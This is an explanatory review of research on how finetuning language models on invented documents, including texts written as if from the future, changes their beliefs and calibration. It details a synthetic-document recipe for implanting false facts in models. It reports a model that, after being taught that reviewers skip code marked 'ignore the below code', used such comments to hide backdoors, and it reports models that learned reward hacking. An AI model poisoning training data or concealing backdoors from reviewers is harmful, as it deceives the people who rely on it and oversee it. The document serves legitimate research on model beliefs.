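# Training language models on documents from an invented future: effects on belief and calibration

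## What these documents are and how a model's confidence is measured

A fabricated retrospective document is a text that somebody writes today as if from a later date, when a question that is now open has been answered. An example is an encyclopedia entry "from 2045" on ancient life on Mars. Informed people currently disagree about whether the planet ever had life. In the entry, two laboratories found fossil microbes in returned rock samples in 2038, and the last prominent sceptic conceded a year later. Most of the text is about how to classify the organisms. It is written in the flat past tense of a reference work, though nobody yet knows whether any of it will come true.

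Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by predicting it, and the text they train on affects what they later output as fact. Training on the 2045 entry, or on thousands like it, might therefore raise a model's confidence that Mars once had life. It might also make the model's confidence a worse guide to how open questions turn out. No published experiment seems to have varied the retrospective framing while holding the claim fixed, so the evidence has to come from related experiments that each test part of the question.

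The 2045 entry differs from similar kinds of writing because it carries no warning to readers and no record yet exists that could contradict it. A forecast is also about an unsettled future, but its author writes from the present and usually gives a probability, or at least says "probably". A novel set in 2045 may contain the same sentences, but its cover and dialogue show that it is fiction. Counterfactual history, such as an account of Napoleon winning at Waterloo, departs from a past that anyone can look up. Records can also contradict a false report about the past, and a model trained on those records has already seen evidence against the report.

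Experimenters can vary how much of a model's existing knowledge conflicts with a false statement. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, sorted roughly ten thousand invented facts into four groups on this basis. Some contradicted strong world knowledge, and some were false but plausible. Others concerned events before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, and the rest concerned events after it, where the model has no earlier knowledge to conflict with them. A contested question doesn't fit neatly into these groups, because the event that settles it comes after the cutoff but the debate starts before it. The training text already contains years of dispute about Mars, for example, so a model already has some confidence in a claim, perhaps 60%, when it is given the invented entry. The probability that a model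 gives to a claim is usually called its credence.

### From text to model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. It does this by reducing the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each of those tokens.

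Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a base model learns the distribution of language in a large body of text during this stage. The model can reproduce that text's errors too. Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller and more selected set of texts. One variety, synthetic document finetuning, uses generated documents that all assume some chosen claim is true. Much of the evidence on implanted beliefs comes from this method. Post-training turns a base model into a usable assistant. It includes, for example, finetuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal strengthens the preferred ones.

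Fabricated retrospective documents could enter the training data at pretraining, because somebody posted them on the web, or at finetuning, because a developer added them. Both stages use the same loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the text. The loss on a sentence about fossil microbes on Mars falls when the model gives that sentence a higher probability, whether or not the microbes existed.

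### Reading a credence

Sutradhar and Roger say a model believes a claim if it behaves as if the claim were true. This definition is enough for the experiments and doesn't require a view about inner experience. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether it also makes sense to speak of a model's *degrees* of belief. They took 500 cases from each of three domains: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the hidden werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They gave each model 16 different prompts for every case. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet at given odds. If the model acts as though it has a degree of belief about a case, one hidden number should predict all its answers about that case.

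For the strongest models, Smolin and Wilder could use the decisions to predict the probability answers, or the reverse, and rank held-out answers correctly in about 80 to 95% of comparisons. These predictions were much less accurate for weak models. In the strongest models, the answer to a single request for a probability also had over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other answers. In weak models, that one answer was a much poorer summary. This is a concern because experiments on implanted facts often use small models (Sutradhar and Roger's main one, Qwen3-8B, has about 8 billion weights).

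Researchers measure credences in three main ways, one of which is to look directly at token probabilities. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a common version, P(True). The prompt contains a statement and offers two options, A for correct and B for incorrect, and the score is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the model puts 0.45 on A, 0.30 on B and the remainder on other tokens, its credence by this measure is 0.6. Sutradhar and Roger use a similar method when they ask whether a named thing is real or fictional and compare the probabilities of the two words. They average over three wordings and three sets of background instructions, which is sensible because phrasing can change the result.

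The second way is to ask the model for a probability, such as "70%". This stated number is often all that a user will see. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then give a probability, about half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had happened to produce before answering. Because a single stated number is noisy, careful experimenters average many.

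A probe is a small classifier that can be used without asking the model for an answer. Researchers train it on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to an output, while keeping the model fixed. To get a truth probe, they feed the model statements already known to be true or false, train the classifier to separate the two, and then apply it to new statements. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that raw probe scores are not probabilities, and that even after a statistical correction makes them behave like probabilities, they need not equal the model's credence.

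This problem is worse for open questions. *Toward a Graded Measure* gives its probes a third category, "neither", and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) shows why that may be useful. A probe trained only on true and false statements, tested on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, gave confident "true" or "false" labels to statements that were neither. Nobody can yet label the Mars claim, so a confident probe reading on it could be an artefact of having only two categories.

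The three readings can differ for the same model. *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts earlier findings that stated confidence predicted whether a model would go on to commit to an answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while adjusted token probabilities did track correctness. Studies also differ on which reading is best. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated numbers better calibrated than sampled probabilities, whereas Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which reviews both results, shows that which reading does better can change with the measuring procedure even when the answers stay the same. So if training on retrospective documents moved a model's stated number about Mars from 60% to 90%, we couldn't tell from that alone whether the token probabilities or the activations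 had moved too. The training might have changed mainly how the model talks about Mars.

### Scoring a credence

Calibration is the match between credences and outcomes. In the standard example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Calibration does not require much knowledge. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

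Expected calibration error directly measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of predictions that were correct, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* to test a small model built for forecasting real events. The model's stated confidence was too high. A probe on its activations, trained to estimate whether each forecast was correct, had a much lower calibration error than the stated confidence, and the same held for two models from another family.

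A weakness of expected calibration error is that a model can push it towards zero by always giving the overall success rate. Scoring rules avoid this by grading each prediction separately. If p is the credence and y is the outcome (1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if not), the Brier score is (p − y)², averaged over all predictions, and lower is better. A credence of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. The log score is −log p for a true claim and −log(1 − p) for a false one, so the same credence scores 0.36 if the claim is true and 1.20 if it is false (with natural logarithms). The two scores differ most at the extremes. A credence of 0.99 in a false claim gives a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but a log score of 4.6, and the log score grows without limit as the credence in a false claim approaches 1.

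Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. For the Brier score, if a claim is true with probability q, the expected score of a credence p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at p = q.

Pretraining also uses the log score as its loss, applied to the next token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to explain why base models tend to be calibrated though nobody trains them to be. If a model's favourite answer is right only 60% of the time when the model gives it 70%, moving some probability away from the favourite in all those cases would lower the loss, and a well-trained model should already have made that adjustment. The paper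 proves that a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. Applying this result to real training is partly conjecture. In more than 650 evaluations, though, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while models after reinforcement-style post-training were often overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, mainly on mathematics.

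They compared three models from a single lineage: a base model, a version finetuned on example conversations with the ordinary log loss, and a version that then went through preference training, which uses a different objective. The last was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Finetuning on documents also uses the log loss, so there is no reason to think that the procedure by itself harms calibration. The risk comes from the content, because the log loss rewards a model for matching its training text, and calibration on that text carries over to the world only as far as the text is accurate. For the Mars entry, the "correct" answer is whatever its author chose to write.

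### Why one open question is not enough

Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, so a single prediction can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated. Suppose training raises a model's credence that fossils will be found on Mars from 0.6 to 0.9. There is no outcome to score yet, and even once there is, a single result will be compatible with either number. If fossils are found, 0.9 will get the better score, but claims with a true probability of 0.6 also come true more often than not.

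A test therefore needs a large set of questions that were still open when the model's training text ended and have since been resolved. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated one such set of some 52,000 forecasting questions from about 248,000 news articles. An experimenter could write retrospective documents for half of a set like this, some with the right outcome and some with the wrong one, train the model on them, and score its credences before and after training.

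Measuring calibration takes a fairly large number of questions. With 20 questions at a credence of 0.7, the share that come true will miss 70% by about ten percentage points from luck alone (one standard error), which is too coarse to tell 0.7 from 0.6. With 500 questions, the error falls to about two points. The questions should also be reasonably independent, since 500 variations on whether one space mission succeeds are closer to one question than to 500. The choice of score matters too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that AUROC, a popular measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, does not change if a model inflates all its confidences by the same amount. If retrospective documents made a model uniformly more confident, an experiment that tracked only AUROC would not detect it.

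### What an invented document is worth as evidence

A single shift in credence can still be unreasonable, even if nobody can call it miscalibrated, because one can ask whether the evidence supported it. Bayes' rule gives the standard. In its odds form,

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this document if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A credence of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1.

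A reader who knows that somebody made up the 2045 entry this year should treat it as one person's opinion. The author can't see 2045, so whether Mars really had life can affect the entry only through evidence already available today, which may have shaped the author's opinion. If that opinion is no better than a coin toss, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 0.6. If the author is well informed, and such people write the "yes" version 1.2 times as often when yes is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.8 and the credence to 0.64. The invented laboratories and the conceding sceptic add no evidence, and a thousand entries generated on one person's instruction still carry only that person's opinion.

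The rule allows a bigger shift in some cases. An entry may contain a real argument, or a true fact about Martian chemistry that the reader did not know, and either should count as much as it would in an ordinary article. The reader may also be unsure that the text is invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the entry is a genuine later report, and that an inventor would write "yes" half the time regardless of the truth. The likelihood ratio is then (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5), or about 1.2, and the credence again ends near 0.65. If the chance of a genuine report is 50%, the ratio is 3 and the credence is 0.82.

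A person in 2026 cannot encounter a genuine document from 2045, but a language model can encounter genuine text from after its pretraining data ends, because developers sometimes finetune models on text from the following year. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes this point and argues that a model faced with a future date has to determine whether the text is really from later or is "from the internet now but claiming to be from the future". The paper also reports informal evidence from a model of the time, which often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic (an article could be rejected when dated 2050 and accepted when dated 2100), so it is weak support for any stable rule.

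### What training might do

A network learns to predict text, and it need not follow Bayes' rule while it trains. A body of retrospective documents could affect its credences in two simple ways.

Suppose first that the model keeps kinds of document apart. Faced with a question, it in effect estimates what kind of text the question belongs to and answers as that kind of text would:

P(claim | question) = Σₛ P(s | question) × P(claim | s)

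The sum runs over document types s. For example, the question might get a weight of 0.9 on ordinary text and 0.1 on retrospective text. If the Mars claim has a probability of 0.6 in ordinary text and 1.0 in retrospective text, the credence is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.64, so the retrospective documents raise it only slightly above the 0.6 for ordinary text.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use an equation of the same form, with hidden "concepts" such as a personality in place of document types. They gave models a growing number of examples in the prompt and used Bayes' rule to predict how fast the models' behaviour would switch from one concept to another. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.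 This is good evidence that the formula can describe how a model uses its prompt (in-context learning), but it doesn't show whether the formula also describes how a model's weights change in training.

In the other case, the model does not distinguish between types of text, and its credence in a claim follows the claim's frequency across everything it has read. The blog essay *Writing For The AIs* considers this possibility for religious opinion: if an AI takes a weighted average of all the text in its corpus, one thoughtful essay has almost no influence, while people who publish 5,000 novels have a lot. In the formula, each type's weight is then its share of the training text, whatever the question looks like.

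The gap between the two cases grows with the number of documents. If retrospective entries make up 90% of the text about Mars, a model that pools all the text has a credence of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.96. Now suppose a second model separates the types of text, and a plainly worded question is a hundred times as typical of ordinary text as of retrospective entries. The weight on the retrospective type is then 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1), or about 0.08, and the credence is 0.63. A prompt made to look like the documents, headed "Encyclopedia, 2045 edition", would distinguish the two models, because the second model's credence would jump towards 1 while the pooling model's would stay at 0.96.

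There are reasons to expect a model to keep different kinds of documents somewhat separate. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) argues that models infer from context what sort of author is writing and continue in the same manner. Labels can help, as in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), where researchers put each document's web address in front of it during pretraining, so that a meme about Apple's chief executive and a financial report about him were labeled differently. They found that the labels work mainly by grouping documents by source. But models may also come to depend on labels. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with such labels became worse at inferring the hidden type of a text from a short prompt,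 and most user questions are short prompts.

*Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of implanted facts, provides the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with separation. The experimenters asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to rate how synthetic their training documents looked. On most topics, it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as much so as documents that opened with an explicit warning. Training on those documents still shifted the model's beliefs, and afterwards it rated documents on the implanted topic as more realistic than before. Either the model did not detect during training what it could report when asked, or it did and its beliefs changed anyway. A model's ability to spot an invented document therefore does not guarantee that the document will have less effect on its beliefs during training.

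## Implanting false facts with synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on generated documents that all assume a chosen claim. It is the closest thing to a controlled test of how invented documents affect a model's beliefs. If the claim doesn't contradict basic facts about the world, the model usually comes to treat it as knowledge. Few of the documents are written as if from a later date, but like the 2045 entry on Mars, they are invented and take their claims for granted.

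### Making the documents

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that most later work follows. The procedure starts with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world where the false claim is true, including background, reasons and consequences. The paper's examples include the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F with frozen butter in the batter (the usual advice is 350°F and soft butter). The 2045 entry could serve almost unchanged as the universe context for a claim about fossils on Mars.

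A language model does the rest of the writing. It extracts a list of key facts from the universe context and, for each fact, brainstorms types of document that might mention it online, such as news articles or textbook chapters. It turns each type into more specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea. Finally, it critiques and rewrites every document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

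The model under study then trains on these documents as if they were more pretraining text. In *Believe It or Not*, a typical run used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. Generating them cost around $80 per claim. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short marker before each synthetic document, but did not train the model to predict the marker.

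The web pages and the marker are meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim where it isn't relevant. Without them, a model trained on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, was more likely to mention the drug in answer to distantly related questions. A model's tendency to mention a claim is separate from its confidence in it. When the researchers told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, the models sometimes named the implanted claim, but they named it about as often when told that what they had learned was true.

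### Using a claim and judging it

To test for belief, Wang and colleagues wrote a second universe context for the true version of each claim and built four tests from the pair. Two were multiple-choice tests, one on details of the false story and one in which the model chose between the false and true versions. In the third, the model answered an open question and a second model judged which version the answer fitted. In the strictest test, Generative Distinguish, the model was given both contexts and had to reason about which was more likely to be true.

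The tests covered Claude 3.5 Haiku and three other models. In every class of claim tested, training moved the models' answers to multiple-choice and open questions towards the implanted claims. On Generative Distinguish, agreement with the implanted claims fell steadily as they became less plausible. A Haiku model trained on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve a physics problem, but picked the inverse square law when given descriptions of both side by side.

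In another experiment, the researchers implanted the false claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then instructed the model to hide backdoors in a user's software. The model sometimes added such comments, apparently to conceal the backdoors, although its score on Generative Distinguish for this claim was close to zero. An implanted claim can therefore affect what a model does even when the model would call it false if asked to compare the true and false versions.

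### Training compared with prompting and editing

*Believe It or Not* extended this work to 24 claims, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B, and sorted them into the four classes that Sutradhar and Roger later used.

| Class | Number of claims | Example | What the model already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Strong contrary knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane | Contrary technical knowledge |
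| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing about the event |

The researchers compared training on documents with two methods that require less compute, prompting and direct editing. They prompted the model with background instructions, having a Claude model write 20 persuasive sets per claim and keeping the most effective. They edited the model directly with AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model links a subject to a new object, such as "cake" to "450°F".

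A claim that a model has absorbed should affect its work on other topics. The researchers tested this with practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven; questions about consequences, such as the safety rules in a commercial bakery; and Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of guesses. A bakery's maintenance budget, for example, depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Prompting and document training both produced answers that fitted the implanted claims, while editing largely failed. Document training sometimes affected answers on distant topics, as when a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

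Prompted models and models trained on documents responded differently when the researchers challenged the false claims. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered agreement with the claims only slightly in the trained models, but by a lot in the prompted ones. When asked to find the error in a passage that supported the claim, the trained models usually failed, except on the least plausible claims.

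The researchers also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against each claim for four turns. The implanted story said that Kansas voters passed the 2022 amendment by 52% to 48%, when in fact 59% rejected it. When challenged, the trained model defended the false result with made-up details about high turnout in rural counties. A prompted model conceded by the end that its story was "indeed problematic" but didn't quite abandon it.

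More reasoning made little difference either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before it answers, and used four methods to lengthen its reasoning. None of the methods consistently lowered agreement with the claims, and the model changed its position on a claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Beyond about 1,200 tokens, the model only repeated itself, so the result may not apply to models that can reason productively for much longer.

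A simulated web search that returned the true account was one form of pressure that did substantially reduce agreement with the implanted claim. But the original model, which could identify most of these claims as false, moved about as far the other way when the search returned the false account. Much of the drop therefore probably reflects how readily these models follow authoritative text in their context, regardless of what they learned in training.

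The researchers also tested whether the trained models were just playing along with the documents. They put the models in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, and compared them with a model prompted to pretend that the claim was true. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model dropped the claim much more often than the trained ones did. This is fairly good evidence against simple role-play, at least for moderately plausible claims.

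### Truth probes on implanted facts

Wang and colleagues also used a truth probe to examine the models' internal activations. They built it from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish, subtracting the average activations on the incorrect translations from the average on the correct ones. The probe was about 95% accurate on simple statements about cities and the sizes of numbers. On the trained models, it tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false.

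*Believe It or Not* found the same with a different probe, but that probe also labelled claims true when they came only from a prompt, and prompted models often give up such claims under pressure. An ordinary truth probe therefore can't separate a lasting belief from one that the model holds only while the prompt is there. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it, which would be a serious confound for false claims that sound plausible.

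The researchers therefore designed a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single Llama model with 8 billion weights and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe's training data now included implanted falsehoods, and the implanted true facts kept it from succeeding just by recognising material from synthetic documents. It identified most of the implanted false facts, but failed on every claim about events after the cutoff and on three of the five about events before it.

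A probe can detect an implanted claim even if the model believes it, because training can leave traces other than disbelief. When the researchers broke the probe down into more interpretable features, some responded to false statements, as expected. One responded to "what if" scenarios, which suggests that the model may store some implanted facts a little like hypotheticals. Others responded to whether something was normal or conventional. These may have been picking up on words of surprise, which were much more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

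Sutradhar and Roger reached a similar result with a different method. They used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model answered. When a model had been trained on documents about one false fact, these words barely appeared for that fact, but they did appear for false facts it had not been trained on. Training had changed how the model handled that claim without making it accept falsehoods in general.

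### Claims about events after the cutoff

After-cutoff claims are the class closest to an invented future, but their results are the hardest to interpret because the models often agreed with the false version before training on the synthetic documents. Both studies used newsworthy true events, which tend to be surprising, and the false version was often that the surprising event didn't happen. For example, a model that had last read about Syria before December 2024 would reasonably expect the government to survive, so training on documents that said it had survived reinforced what the model already tended to believe.

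Many of the models also declined to answer, on the grounds that the event came after their knowledge cutoff. In *Believe It or Not*, the original model declined about 50% of the open questions on these claims, and the trained model about 20%. The researchers excluded these refusals and reported agreement only among the remaining answers, which can hide much of the change. For example, if 80% of the answers agreed with the claim before training and 95% after, the reported figure would rise by 15 percentage points, but the share of all questions on which the model asserts the claim would rise from 40% to 76%. "I can't know that yet" is often the best answer to an open question, so a fall in refusals may matter more than a rise in agreement.

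The harder probe failed on every after-cutoff claim, which suggests that implanted futures can pass for knowledge, but the test covered very few claims in a fairly small model. The published list also includes the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which did happen. The list may give the true version of that item by mistake, but if the model trained on it as printed, the probe correctly classified it as true. If truth probes partly track plausibility, they would tend to classify these claims as true anyway.

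Wang and colleagues collected genuine articles about real events after the model's cutoff, then trained on either those articles or an equal number of tokens of synthetic documents about the same events. The synthetic documents taught the events about as well as the genuine articles, and sometimes better. Both sets described a future the model had not read about. If it had heavily discounted the synthetic documents for being invented, it should have learned less from them.

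Some of Sutradhar and Roger's training documents are even closer to the 2045 entry. One is an essay called "Goodbye to the Great Red Spot", which describes how a spacecraft confirmed on 11 December 2026 that the storm on Jupiter had vanished. The paper appeared in November 2026, before the supposed confirmation, but the essay describes it as a past event and says that textbooks now refer to the storm in the past tense. The claim isn't contested, since hardly anybody expected the storm to disappear that month, and it shows that a claim about events after a model's training cutoff need not be plausible. In another of their examples, the physics laboratory CERN discovers a "chrono force" in March 2026.

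The main experiment compared two ways of giving Qwen3-8B a false fact. For each of 25 facts, the researchers trained a separate model on 10,000 documents about that fact alone. They also trained one general model to accept whatever fact appeared in a special tag in its prompt, and tested it on facts it had never seen. The general model came close to the single-fact models on some kinds of question, but did worse than them in every test on facts about events after the training cutoff. The researchers counted an answer as a success only if the model used the fact without citing the prompt. When the general model had no earlier knowledge of an event, it tended to cite the tag as its source, whereas the single-fact models had no tag to cite.

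### What makes a claim take hold

In *Believe It or Not*, the best predictor of whether a model would agree with a false claim after training was the probability it gave the claim beforehand. The researchers measured this by giving the original model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option and recording the log-probability of the false one. Across the 24 claims, this prior log-likelihood accounted, on most tests, for roughly 60% of the variation in agreement after training (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a much weaker predictor.

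Prior plausibility predicts how much a model agrees with a claim after training, not how far training moved it. Even if training had no effect, a model would agree more with claims it already found likely. But the egregious claims were also harder to implant by several other measures, so prior plausibility probably does matter. If so, a contested claim should be easy to implant, because the documents have little disbelief to overcome if the model already gives, say, fossils on Mars a probability of 0.6.

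Agreement also depends on the number of documents. The researchers trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and agreement usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, agreement on direct questions was high for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff. With more documents, agreement kept rising for egregious claims and on the test that shows the model both versions side by side.

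Repeating a smaller set of documents can partly substitute for writing new ones. With total training held fixed, the researchers cut the number of distinct documents substantially without hurting results for the more plausible claims, but results for the less plausible ones got worse. For the claim that programmers use "ignore below" comments to have reviewers skip code, agreement on open questions fell from 80% to 50% when the model saw 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 once. A single essay about Mars is far less than any of these quantities, but a developer could easily generate 10,000 of them.

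The researchers tested the effect of variety by keeping the total at 40,000 documents and changing how many different writing prompts had produced them. At the low end, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Greater variety made little difference to how the model answered direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on tasks where the model had to apply the claim to something else. A model that has read a claim in recipes, equipment manuals and training courses has more chances to connect it with the rest of its knowledge.

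Synthetic documents also implant beliefs better when they are consistent with one another. Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step greatly increased belief, but they added a correction in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts was not given the universe context, so its drafts sometimes contradicted one another, and rewriting had fixed the contradictions. Without the bug, rewriting helped only modestly. *Believe It or Not* then varied the features separately, starting from poor drafts, and found that agreement with the universe context and clear statements of the claim helped a lot, while realism mattered much less. Changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents had little effect, and warnings that the documents were false weakened belief mainly for the egregious claims.

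These findings suggest that retrospective documents would have the most effect if they all described the same future. If one entry had fossils turning up in 2038, another had them in 2041, and a third reported sterile samples, the model would have no single story to learn. Expressions of doubt, such as a forecaster writing "fossils were probably found", might also weaken the effect, but the experiments provide little evidence on this because the usual pipelines remove them. Sutradhar and Roger's final editing step, for example, deletes hedging along with any hint of the true fact.

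Larger models didn't resist implanted claims any better. *Believe It or Not* implanted six claims in models with between 1 and 72 billion weights, and agreement with the claims stayed level or rose with size. First training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the technique also made no difference. But these models dated from 2025 or earlier. Sutradhar and Roger, whose own models had at most 27 billion weights, expect more capable models to have stronger prior beliefs and to notice conflicts more often, which could make false facts harder to implant.

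### Agreement is not credence

Nearly all these results are rates of agreement, meaning the share of answers that fit the implanted claim. A rate of agreement can be very different from a credence. A model that always asserted whichever version it found more likely would agree with the claim 100% of the time whether its credence was 0.55 or 0.99. If training moved its credence only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.55, its agreement would jump from zero to 100%. Real models sample their answers, which makes the mismatch less extreme but doesn't remove it.

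The scoring can make this worse. For its open-ended questions, *Believe It or Not* used a judge to label each answer as fitting the false version, the true version or neither clearly, and discarded the unclear ones. An answer such as "scientists disagree, though most lean towards yes" would probably be discarded, although a calibrated model should often answer that way when a question is unsettled.

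Direct evidence shows that models can make the same assertion but differ internally. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The trained models gave similar wrong answers to open-ended questions, but in multiple-choice questions their token probabilities still favoured the correct answers. A truth probe separated the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth less well than before. A researcher who recorded only the open-ended answers would have concluded that the models' beliefs had changed.

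The same team then took 12 recent news events whose real outcomes the model strongly favoured, and taught it a false outcome for each in two ways. One dataset came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other described a world where the false outcome and its consequences had happened, much as a retrospective document would. To measure how much of the old belief survived, the team subtracted the average probe score of the false statements from that of the true ones, and divided by the spread of scores on unrelated text. A positive number means that the true statements still score higher on average.

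All the models trained on the instructed answers asserted the false outcome, but how much they still believed the true one varied widely. Most models trained on the coherent worlds scored below zero, meaning that they came to rank the false outcome above the true one. This suggests that a full account of how a question was settled implants a claim more deeply than bare assertion does. The evidence is only suggestive for retrospective documents about open questions, because it comes from question-and-answer data and from events whose real outcomes the model already favoured.

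Tests of belief may also fail to predict what a model does after further training, even if it passes many of them. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a test to collect the reward without doing the task, and models that learn it can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. The trained model expressed the new view when asked directly, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate. The researchers hoped this new belief would protect it from the wider misbehaviour. But after it learned to reward hack, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on their misalignment measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

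In the same study, documents worked better when they created a new association, in this case between reward hacking and certain ethical views, than when they had to override an old one. Teaching a model the outcome of an open question may involve some of each, since the outcome is new to the model but the debate is not. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that, after training, researchers have to check for an implanted belief with much the same methods as for any other belief, and that all the weaknesses of those methods still apply.

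Most of the implanted claims are also known to be false. The tests depend on this because they compare each false claim with a true version, and the opponent in a debate needs facts to cite. Nobody knows whether there has been life on Mars, so the natural alternative to the 2045 entry is another invented entry, in which the rock samples turned out to be sterile.

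## Facts learned in training and whether their source matters

Suppose a model trains on both Mars entries, and the one with fossils carries the name of a respected encyclopedia while the one with sterile samples comes from an anonymous forum. Most human readers would give the first more weight. Language models can also learn to favour one source over another, but the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which training had already shown them that the source was reliable. Impressive names in the text seem to have much less effect.

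Either entry can affect an answer only through out-of-context learning, in which a model uses information that was in its training data but is not in the prompt.

### Chatbots known only by description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this ability in *Taken out of context*. They finetuned GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. According to these descriptions, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The training data included no example replies from the chatbots. The researchers then gave the model ordinary questions in English and asked how Pangolin would reply. The prompt named Pangolin but didn't mention German, so the model had to rely on the descriptions from training.

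After training on 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description, GPT-3 gave the right kind of answer at most 6% of the time, up from 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise in their scoring. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Adding worked examples from other chatbots did not help unless the data also contained paraphrases. The model did better than the untrained one even when only a tenth of the training texts were paraphrases.

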